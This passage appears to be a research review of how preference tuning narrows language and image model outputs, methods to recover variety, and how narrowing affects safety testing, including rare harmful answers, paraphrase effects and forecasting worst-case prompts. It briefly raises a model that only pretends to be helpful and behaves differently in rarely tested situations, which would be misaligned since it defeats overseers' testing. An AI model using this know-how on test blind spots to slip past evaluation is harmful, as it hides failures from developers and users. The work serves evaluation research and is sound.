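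The formula for the exact RLHF optimum applies to images and videos as well as to text, and Liu and colleagues use it to explain collapse in image models. Flaws in different rewards shift probability towards different outputs. These have been glossy images in one case and slow videos in another, whereas typicality bias in text would favour familiar phrasing.

Some differences in training make the image results look more severe than those for text. DRaFT uses the exact gradient of the reward, which isn't directly possible for text because a language model chooses discrete tokens. The image experiments also tend to optimize heavily for one reward, sometimes with only a few dozen prompts, while developers of commercial models can combine several rewards and stop training earlier. A halving of DreamSim distance under GRPO shows that reward tuning can make a model's outputs much more alike, but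 it is a poor estimate of how much this has happened in any particular product.

Dynamic degree measures how much moves within a clip, and its average can fall without any loss of variety between clips. A tuned model might make slower videos while varying the setting, camera angle and action as much as before, or it might keep all of its motion but produce almost the same scene every time, which the motion scores would not show. Neither video study reports how much clips generated from the same prompt differ before and after tuning, the comparison Kirk and colleagues made for summaries. So far, there is good evidence that preference tuning can make videos more static, but very little about whether it makes them more alike.

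## Whether the lost variety can be recovered

If changing only the prompt brings back answers that a model stopped giving after tuning, then tuning made those answers unlikely but did not erase them. Their return after retraining is weaker evidence, because retraining can also teach a model answers it had lost. In image models, changing only the starting noise brought back some variety. The closest equivalent for a language model is to change the prompt and leave the weights alone.

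### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling as a way around typicality bias. The prompt tells the model to write five answers instead of one, sample them at random from its full distribution, and give a probability for each. A variant asks only for answers with a stated probability below 10%. The model writes all five in one reply, and a program keeps them all or picks one at random, either with equal chances or weighted by the stated probabilities. The model writes these probabilities as text, so they may not match the ones it uses to choose tokens.

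Suppose tuning has raised the dinner model's probability of soup to 90%. Asked for a dinner idea ten separate times, it will suggest soup about nine times. But if it is asked for three ideas at once, its most likely reply lists three different dishes, so risotto and tacos appear too. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for a probability with each item also moves the list closer to the proportions the model learned in pretraining. They tested this by asking Claude 4 Sonnet for US states and averaging its stated probabilities over ten trials. The averages were close to the states' frequencies in a public pretraining corpus (KL divergence 0.12), while direct requests kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas.

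The main tests of verbalized sampling covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt. The method raised semantic diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly. Larger models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as their smaller versions. On poems, average quality was comparable to that of the other methods, but the smaller models' writing got worse.

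Human raters also compared pairs of answers, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list without probabilities provides nearly all of the improvement for jokes but hardly helps for stories, so the probabilities seem to matter for stories.

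On 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, verbalized sampling found more of the right answers, and almost everything it returned was still correct. The variety was also useful for training other models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 maths problems with each method, then fine-tuned smaller models on the problems and worked solutions. Before this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests. Afterwards, they averaged 30.6% with problems from direct requests, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

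The most informative test measured the semantic diversity of poems across the training stages of Tülu 3 70B. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct requests, diversity fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30% at every tuned stage. After DPO, verbalized sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct requests. By these figures, it restored about 56% of the diversity that direct requests had lost through tuning.

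DPO roughly halved the variety of the model's default poems but barely changed the variety it produced with the new prompt. On this task, DPO seems to have made other poems unlikely without removing the model's ability to write them. The fall from 45% to 30% happened by the end of SFT, and the prompt didn't reverse it. Some of that remaining gap may consist of bad poems that aren't worth recovering.

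When a model gives five answers in one reply, each depends on the ones before it, so the model can avoid repetition and the answers are not independent samples. A user who wants one surprising answer still has to ask for five and pick one. Asking for too many also lowers quality, which is why Zhang and colleagues usually asked for only five.

Vaguer requests for variety work less well. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) tried three system prompts that asked for uncommon or original answers. They used NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's ten answers to a prompt are meaningfully different. The prompts raised the tuned Qwen3 4B's average from 2.6 different answers to 3.8, still far below its base model's 8.8. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B's average rose only from 5.16 to 5.21. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tested a stronger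 prompt, which asked for several stories in one conversation and told the model to vary them. This raised the entropy of the stories' meanings but still left a gap between tuned and base models.

### Switching off visible reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their work on Olmo 3 that changes at inference time can't fix diversity collapse on their own. They started each of the Think models' replies with an empty reasoning block, so that the model went straight to its answer, and then compared the final answers as before. This change is very different from verbalized sampling, which may explain why their conclusion seems to contradict the results for that method.

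Without reasoning, the answers were almost exactly as alike as they had been with it, whether the model had been through SFT only, SFT and DPO, or the full training. The two small exceptions were stories and IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. The average distance between answers rose by 0.046 for stories, about 14% of what tuning had removed, and by 0.025 for IFEval, about 16% of the loss. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32%, depending on the task.

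The two findings are compatible. With an empty reasoning block, the model still receives a request for one answer in the same chat format, and a model that has learned to suggest soup can do so without thinking first. Verbalized sampling changes the request, which makes a different kind of reply the most likely one. The Olmo 3 test is good evidence that the reasoning format wasn't causing the narrowness, but it doesn't rule out recovering the lost variety through other prompts.

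Reasoning models respond to verbalized sampling. Zhang and colleagues had models play people deciding how much to donate to a children's charity, and compared the amounts with those that real participants gave. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models whose answers were used as Think's SFT data, was among the models that improved most with the method. But they didn't test the Think models. SFT had narrowed those models severely, so the method could recover less of their variety.

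### Narrowing a base model with a few words

Yang and colleagues instead tried to make a base model behave like a tuned one. The base version of Llama 3 70B wrote most of each answer. Whenever its most likely next word had a low probability, a much smaller tuned model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, supplied one word before the base model continued. Most of these insertions came near the start of the answer, and the branching factor then dropped.

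The base model's weights never changed, and the small model contributed only isolated words, so the narrow continuations must already have been available in the base model. Yang and colleagues think that stock opening words such as "Sure" lead a tuned model to them. But the procedure inserts words exactly where the base model is least certain, so some of the drop may come from removing its most open choices rather than from the continuations that the inserted words lead to.

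*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* supports the same interpretation with a simpler comparison. Prompting a base model to act as an assistant changed its answers in much the same way as fine-tuning did. Both removed irrelevant content and produced longer answers that combined information the base model would have spread across several answers.

These experiments can't show that a tuned model retains its earlier range of behaviour, only that the narrower behaviour was already possible before tuning. Verbalized sampling provides more direct evidence that the wider range survives.

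If an answer's opening words determine so much of the rest, recovering variety should do the least harm early in the answer. Yang and colleagues let a reasoning model write the first 25 or 200 tokens of its answers to exam questions, then sampled new continuations from those points. Forcing the model to branch at either point substantially lowered its accuracy. New information can widen a model's options with less harm. When a model acting as an agent received a message that an event had ruined part of its plan, its branching factor was higher than when the message reported normal progress. The effect was smaller in heavily tuned models.

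### Choosing preference pairs for variety

Other researchers have changed the training itself, often only in which answers go into the preference pairs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced DivPO, which samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. The preferred answer is the most unusual of those close to the top score, and the rejected answer is the least unusual of those close to the bottom score. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss.

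Suppose a pool of ten answers contains soup six times, tacos once, burnt toast twice and a raw potato once. If soup scores highest and the potato lowest, ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer soup to the potato. DivPO would train it to prefer tacos to burnt toast. Lanchantin and colleagues decided which answers were unusual using the model's own probabilities, the frequency of words in the pool, or the judgement of another language model.

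In one test, models invented people by giving a first name, a city of birth and a job. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct called more than 10% of them Astrid, and raising the temperature sharply reduced quality. DivPO made these attributes up to 45.6% more varied than DPO did, and up to 30% more varied than in the starting model. In a second test, on keywords for stories, DivPO increased diversity by 74.6% with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

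DivPO did much worse when Samuel and colleagues tested their own version of it on general open-ended prompts. The number of distinct answers changed by 0%, −6% and −4% on three models. This is probably because DivPO's preferred and rejected answers usually differ in quality as well as rarity, so a model can lower the loss by learning about quality alone. A common good answer such as soup is also never among the rejected answers. In the test with invented people, every valid answer had the same reward, so training could make a valid but overused name such as Astrid less likely.

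Samuel and colleagues' own method, ReDiPO, removes the difference in quality and brings in answers from the base model. It builds its pairs as follows:

1. The base model and the tuned model each write 16 answers to a prompt.
2. The tuned model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, keeping their content.
3. Filters remove unsafe answers and any that a reward model scores well below the tuned model's average.
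4. Each remaining answer gets a diversity score, which is one minus its similarity to the closest other answer in the pool.
5. The program pairs answers with similar rewards and marks the one with the higher diversity score as preferred. It keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in diversity.

If soup appears twice in the pool, each soup has a near-identical neighbour and a diversity score close to zero. Tacos have a higher score, so the model learns to prefer tacos to an equally good soup. These are the average numbers of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench:

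| Model | Base | Tuned | DivPO | ReDiPO | Gain over tuned | Share of the lost variety regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 | 134% | 55% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 | 33% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 | 44% | 62% |

When Samuel and colleagues prompted the tuned Llama model to name a combat sport, the answer was boxing eight times out of ten. After further training with ordinary DPO, the answer was boxing every time. After ReDiPO, it was boxing four times, and the other answers included wrestling, judo, karate and Brazilian jiu-jitsu.

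The loss in quality was modest and uneven. Qwen's score for conversation fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10, and Llama's accuracy on IFEval fell from 74.3% to 68.4%, although the confidence intervals overlap for both. Scores on a set of difficult real-world prompts stayed within 0.7 points of the tuned models'. All three models also complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than before.

Increasing variety can greatly worsen a model's conversation and safety. Chung and colleagues, using stories written by people, proposed giving extra weight in the DPO loss to pairs whose preferred answer is unusual. Samuel and colleagues compared this method with ReDiPO on Qwen3 4B, training on creative-writing prompts, for which Chung's method was designed. Chung's method produced more distinct answers (6.8 against 5.9 for ReDiPO), but the model had a lower conversation score (5.3 against 7.4) and complied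 with more harmful requests (30% against 7.5%).

ReDiPO can't show whether the missing answers were still in the tuned model, since the base model supplied many of them as examples. Further tests on Olmo 3 suggest that the choice of pairs matters most. When the program picked pairs at random from the same pool, the count was 5.76, barely above the tuned model's. When it used the base model's answers without rewriting them, the count rose to 6.64, an increase more than half as large as the full method's. Samuel and colleagues didn't report a version that used only the tuned model's own answers, which would have shown how much the base model contributed.

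### Rewarding quality and variety together

Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Their method, Darling, generates eight answers to each prompt and multiplies each answer's quality reward by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

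Suppose all eight answers are equally good and six of them suggest soup. Each soup answer differs from two of the other seven, so it keeps two-sevenths (29%) of its reward, while a single answer suggesting tacos keeps all of its reward. Training therefore raises the probability of tacos and lowers that of soup, even though neither is better. This is close to Sinha and colleagues' correction for common outcomes, with a classifier added to handle answers that differ only in wording.

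Li and colleagues started from models that had already been through preference tuning and trained them on 10,000 prompts from real users. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model judges the answers:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, distinct answers | Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | Llama 3.3 70B, distinct answers | Llama 3.3 70B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tuned release) | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
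| Quality reward only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Darling caused no measured loss of quality, and it won more comparisons than training on quality alone. Li and colleagues suggest that rewarding variety makes a model explore more during training and so find better answers. They saw the same pattern in competition maths, where both pass@1 and pass@k improved.

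For the 8B model, though, Darling mostly prevented further loss. The model finished with 5.49 distinct answers, only slightly more than it started with, while its base version scored 8.79 in Samuel and colleagues' test. The tests aren't identical, but the tuned release scored about the same in both, so most of the original gap probably remained. The 70B model did regain some variety.

The win rates may also fail to reflect some drawbacks. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a single place to buy a leather wallet and adds that they don't need the whole thought process. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with Darling, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long explanation the user had said they didn't want.

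*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* presents another joint reward, which measures variety geometrically. Each answer's embedding is an arrow, and the score is the volume the arrows span. Two arrows in the same direction span no volume, so a repeated answer adds nothing. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) applies a related idea to agents, training them to keep several successful ways of completing a task. It also describes variants of DPO that can record two answers as tied when raters had no preference between them.

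All these methods need a working definition of when two answers differ. They are also limited in practice by the accuracy of the reward model, as is MARA, the correction that gives all good answers equal probability at the optimum. If the reward model wrongly scores a strange answer as good, a bonus for variety will make that answer more common.

### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* proposes a remedy that starts in pretraining. It separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it, so that tuning can change the writing without changing the choice of subject.

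During pretraining, one language model labels each passage with short tags for features such as topic, setting and people, and the model being trained learns to write the tags before the passage. During SFT, each example answer comes with tags, but the training loss ignores almost all of them, so the model learns to write an answer that fits the tags without learning which tags are common in the SFT data. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes tags, such as a location in Baghdad and a character's name, and then writes a story to match, which is the only part the user sees.

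The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and measured the entropy of story features:

| Model size | Base | Ordinary SFT | With tags | With tags in training but not in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 6.26 |
| 1B | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 6.48 |
| 2.5B | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 7.01 |

At the largest model size, the method closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model, but at the middle size it closed only 56%. Average scores on nine knowledge and reasoning tests and scores on grade-school maths were within about 1.5 points of those after ordinary SFT. The tagged models' stories were also more varied at a given level of quality, as judged by a language model.

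The last column is the most relevant to whether variety disappears. It uses the same weights as the column before it, but the model writes the story without the tags. Most of the gain vanishes, and the two smaller models do worse than with ordinary SFT. The same weights can therefore produce a broader range of stories when the model picks a subject first. This fits G. and Lindsey's finding that tuned models settle on a topic before they start writing.

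The method takes a lot of work and computation, because developers have to tag the pretraining data and the model has to generate extra text for every answer. Adding tags only at the SFT stage was much less effective. The tests also stopped at SFT, so they don't show whether the variety would remain after preference tuning. If a reward model gave certain subjects higher scores, preference tuning could still make the model produce the corresponding tags more often.

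A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that SFT's narrowness comes from its training data. The researchers fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary SFT, the variety of the models' stories rose and fell with the variety of the training set. With tags, it depended much less on the training set.

### Matching the variety of human answers

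If SFT copies the variety of its examples, developers can also use it to make a model's answers more varied. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety as the chance that two independent answers to the same question agree, and divided the model's figure by the human figure. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people are, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices. If people chose soup, risotto and tacos with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two of them would agree 38% of the time. If a model's probabilities were 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, two of its answers would agree 82% of the time, giving a ratio of about 2.15.

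They prove that the two chances can't be far apart if the model fits the human answers well. Writing p for the human distribution, q for the model's, and C for the chance of agreement,

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

If the KL divergence is 0.01, for example, the chances differ by at most 0.1. Fine-tuning on samples from p reduces this divergence, so with enough data the model's variety has to approach the human level.

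Skobelev and colleagues tested this on three large opinion surveys by asking four tuned models to answer as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. One of the surveys had over 18,000 combinations of question and group, so the models can't have learned each combination separately. They may have learned something more general, such as how often people in any group disagree.

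Fine-tuning on a small dataset can move a model away from the human level. The fourth model started close to that level, but a little fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.2 on one survey before more data brought it back down. More variety also does not always bring a model closer to what people do. On programming problems, two of the four models wrote programs that were more varied in structure than people's accepted solutions, and fine-tuning made them less varied.

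The main drawback of this method is that developers need many real answers from the population they want to match. The experiments measured how well the models matched people rather than how helpful they were, so they don't show how the method affects general quality. A model can also have the right amount of variety and still give the wrong answers. If people split 70:30 on a question and the model splits 30:70, it has a perfect ratio of 1 even though it favours the less popular answer.

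### What the diversity scores miss

A remedy can raise a diversity score and still leave outputs repetitive in other ways. In one of Samuel and colleagues' examples, Qwen3 4B was asked to invent a monster for a game set underground. The tuned model kept describing the ghost of a lost child. After ReDiPO, all ten monsters counted as distinct, including a stone spider and an obsidian guard. But seven of the ten names contained "Glimmer" or "Gloom", which appeared in none of the base model's names.

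*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, found a similar problem in the structure of stories. Story openings and emotional arcs (the pattern in which a story's mood rises and falls) stayed collapsed even when the researchers used training methods designed to preserve diversity. Their preliminary explanation is that the preference signal contains implicit biases towards certain patterns, which training exploits and amplifies. A bonus based on wording or embeddings may do little to stop this, because a model can earn it by changing the characters and setting while opening every story the same way.

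## Whether narrowing helps oversight or hides rare failures

Developers and auditors can read only a tiny fraction of what a widely used model writes, so they test it before release, check some of its outputs afterwards and infer the rest. Narrowing should make that inference easier, because a narrow model's next answer will probably resemble the ones they have already read. But a new prompt can bring back much of the variety that a model seemed to have lost, so the model may still be able to produce behaviour that never appears in a test.

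### The case for a narrower model

Testers need fewer samples to describe a narrow model's behaviour. If the model gives a certain answer with probability p, the standard error of the share measured in n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). To estimate how often the dinner model suggests soup, with a standard error of one percentage point, testers need 2,500 samples if the true share is 50%, 900 if it is 90%, and 99 if it is 99%. Test results also carry over better to ordinary use, because a user who asks once will probably get the answer the testers saw. And when normal outputs are alike, a monitor can spot a failure more easily, as long as the failure looks different from them.

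Narrowing also makes odd outputs rarer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses using language models to predict what human researchers would write. Pretraining penalises a model heavily for missing things that people write, but only lightly for giving some probability to things that nobody would. A base model therefore sometimes produces text that no person would write. RLHF does roughly the reverse, since it penalises outputs that people wouldn't approve of but tolerates missing some of what people write. Hubinger and colleagues therefore thought mode collapse might even be desirable for safety.

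They raised this possibility but didn't test it. They also saw mode collapse as a warning sign, because the exact optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty doesn't discard equally good answers. If tuned models depart from that optimum by discarding such answers, they may also depart from it in more dangerous ways.

Casper and colleagues wrote that mode collapse can help or harm, depending on the case. If an assistant is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes, a model that always answers "probably" is narrower but more useful than one that answers "yes" nine times in ten and "no" otherwise, because each "probably" conveys the uncertainty. For other goals, such as gender balance among invented characters, people care about the spread of outputs itself.

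They also describe how narrowing can weaken oversight during training. Developers often collect new preference judgements on the model's own outputs. If the reward model overrates soup and the language model comes to suggest only soup, raters never get to say that they prefer tacos, so the error becomes hard to correct.

### What a clean test rules out

The pass@k formula, with a failure rate in place of a success rate, gives the chance that a test will show at least one failure. The table also lists the failures to expect in 100 million uses:

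| Failure rate | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance of seeing one in 10,000 samples | Expected failures in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | over 99.99% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 1% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 0.001% | 0.1 |

The second column also shows how many samples without a failure testers need to rule out a given failure rate. After 3 million such samples, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in a million. After 10,000, they can rule out only rates above about 1 in 3,300 with the same confidence, and a rate just below that would still mean about 30,000 failures in 100 million uses.

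Suppose tuning lowers a failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. A test with 10,000 samples would almost certainly have found the failure before tuning, but afterwards it would miss it about 99% of the time. The failure is harder to detect, but the model is still far safer, because in 100 million uses it would fail about 100 times instead of about a million times.

Making failures rarer may not protect users if a clean test leads the developer to drop other safeguards. Suppose a model fails 1 time in 100, and human reviewers catch 99% of the failures before they reach users. Then 1 output in 10,000 is a failure that reaches users. If tuning lowers the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 and the developer stops the reviews because a short test found no failures, just as many failures reach users as before. Developers can also cancel out the improvement by using the model far more widely or for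 riskier work.

The table assumes that the samples are independent, that testers recognise every failure, and that the test uses the same prompts and settings as real use. A difference in temperature alone can greatly increase the number of samples needed. For example, a failure might begin with a token that has a 1% chance when users run the model at a temperature of 1, with only one other possible token. Testing at a temperature of 0.5 would lower that chance to about 0.01%, so testers would need about 30,000 samples, instead of 300, to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

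### Rare answers to a single prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for rare failures by brute force. They gave five safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests, worded plainly with no attempt to trick the model. For each request they collected one answer made of the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1. Another language model judged which answers were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

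| Model | Single most likely answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

All the models except the smallest looked nearly perfect when judged on one answer per request. The single answers also did not indicate that Phi-4 would do much better than Qwen with repeated sampling.

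The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of requests to Olmo 3. If its error rate is similar across models, its errors can't explain most of the results for Llama and Qwen.

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) likewise conclude in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* that safety tuning usually makes unsafe outputs less likely without eliminating them. They also found that further safety training worked better with a varied set of failures than with failures from ordinary repeated sampling. Testers who keep seeing the same failure from a narrow model learn less about what to fix.

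#### Sampling from a worse model

Sampling each prompt 10,000 times is too expensive for routine testing, and it still says little about a failure with a probability of 1 in a million. Importance sampling is a cheaper method. Testers sample from an altered model that fails often, then weight each failure by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated failure rate = average of [p(y) / q(y)] over the samples, counting only failures

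Here p(y) is the original model's probability for answer y, and q(y) is the altered model's. Suppose the dinner model recommends raw chicken once in 10,000 answers, and an altered version recommends it half the time. Each raw-chicken answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About half the samples have this weight and the others count as zero, so the average is 0.0001, the correct rate. A few dozen samples from the altered model can give a good estimate, whereas the same number from the original would almost certainly contain no failures.

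Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adding a vector to the model's activations that pushed it towards harmful answers. Their estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But they had only 10,000 brute-force samples per prompt to check against, so they couldn't confirm the method's much smaller estimates, such as one of 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

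In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, which retrains a copy of the model to make an event more common while limiting how far the copy moves from the original. They tried it on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 1 in a billion. For one group of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training counted.

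The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate and events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. An error of that size could put the estimate for a 1-in-100-million event anywhere from about 1 in 1.6 billion to 1 in 6 million. This is accurate enough to separate a negligible risk from a serious one, but the tests used small models and events chosen because their probabilities were easy to verify.

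Narrowing can also affect the estimation tool. Training a copy to fail more often can concentrate its probability on a few failures that are easy to find. If the original model can fail in other ways that the copy almost never produces, the estimate will usually be too low, with an occasional huge overestimate when the copy does produce one. Yang and colleagues designed their training method largely to prevent this, but it can't help with failures that nobody has defined.

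### Failures tied to rare prompts

The failures discussed so far are rare answers to a given prompt. A model might instead fail every time on a rare prompt and never on any other.

Suppose one prompt in a million always triggers a failure. Testers who sample 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 common prompts will get a million answers but never see the failure if the trigger isn't among those prompts. If they sample one answer to each of a million prompts drawn at random from real use, they have a 63% chance of finding it. If every prompt instead had a one-in-a-million chance of failure each time it was sampled, both tests would have a 63% chance of finding one. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but only the test with many different prompts has that 63% chance in both.

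Narrowing the answers to each prompt can make failures harder to detect. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly half the time. If half its answers to every wording are wrong, ten samples of one wording will usually reveal the problem. If it is always wrong on half the wordings and always right on the rest, the ten samples will be either all correct or all wrong, and testers will conclude that the model is reliable or useless depending on which wording they picked.

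*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rewording the question consistently accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers from Llama 2's RLHF-tuned chat model than from its base model. That share would also rise if tuning reduced the variation within each wording and left the differences between wordings unchanged, so the result doesn't show that rewording had a larger absolute effect. Either way, repeating one wording reveals a smaller share of the chat model's total variation than of the base model's.

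Rewording a harmful request can greatly change the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated that probability for each version. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. Sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers. A tester using only the original wording would have needed to sample Phi-4 about 3 million times for a good chance of seeing a harmful answer that some users would get in a handful of tries.

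Well-behaved answers to common prompts don't show why a model behaves well. Hubinger and colleagues point out that rewarding helpfulness could produce a model that acts like a helpful AI or one that acts like an AI pretending to be helpful. Both would do equally well on the training objective, and they might behave differently only in situations that testers rarely create.

#### Consistency on easy questions

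Today's leading models are still inconsistent across versions of the same task. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four versions, which differ in details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The researchers sampled six answers to every question.

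The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that score, the five models averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each model could solve every family of four versions at least once in 16 tries, so they lost points because they were unreliable rather than because they completely lacked the ability.

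If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than this, so their errors must be concentrated in a few question families that they often get wrong. This makes testing many different prompts more informative than repeating a few.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Interpreting images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A single person also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The study tested finished releases, so it can't show whether preference tuning made the models more or less consistent. But it shows that a high score on one wording doesn't guarantee a high score on another, even for a heavily tuned model.

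### Forecasting the worst prompts

Since testers can't try every prompt, some researchers estimate how often dangerous prompts occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined a simple version of the problem. Prompts come at random from a known distribution, the model always picks its most likely next token, and the task is to estimate how often it picks a particular token. Ordinary sampling is useless when the event is rare enough, because it returns zero whether the true probability is 1 in 10 billion or far smaller. Their importance-sampling methods search for prompts that make the target token more likely, then correct the estimate for that selection.

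*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same task by breaking a rare event into a series of more common steps. A probability of 1 in a million, for example, could be the product of six steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10. The paper also proposes a better way to score such estimates, because underestimates and overestimates have different consequences. An underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can cause a false alarm or send auditors to the wrong place.

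Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked a more practical question: given a small set of test prompts, how bad will the worst prompt be in a much larger set? They measured the probability of a harmful output for each test prompt, even when the model would almost never produce it. They then looked at how the highest probabilities grew with the number of prompts. If P(n) is the probability exceeded by only one prompt in n, their method assumes a straight line:

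−log(−log P(n)) = a log n + b

The constants a and b come from the ten worst test prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then fail about 1 time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 time in 60. A developer could therefore anticipate a serious problem before seeing any harmful output.

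Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, on two versions of Claude and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed badly. A simpler statistical method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

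Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. A smaller test sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably because the worst prompts often produced that information, which leaves less room for error on this scale.

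The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. It can extrapolate from mildly risky prompts to worse ones of the same kind, but not to a trigger unlike anything in the test set. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, whereas a popular model handles billions of prompts. Such forecasts work best when failure probabilities rise smoothly from prompt to prompt, and would fail for a model that never misbehaves on ordinary prompts but always does on a few strange ones.

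### Does preference tuning shrink the tail?

None of these experiments compares a model's rare failures before and after preference tuning. Angell and colleagues tested only tuned models. Jones and colleagues included base models, but the average errors they report combine base and tuned models and measure how accurate the forecasts were. No published experiment appears to test directly whether preference tuning lowers the probability of the rarest failures or only the average failure rate.

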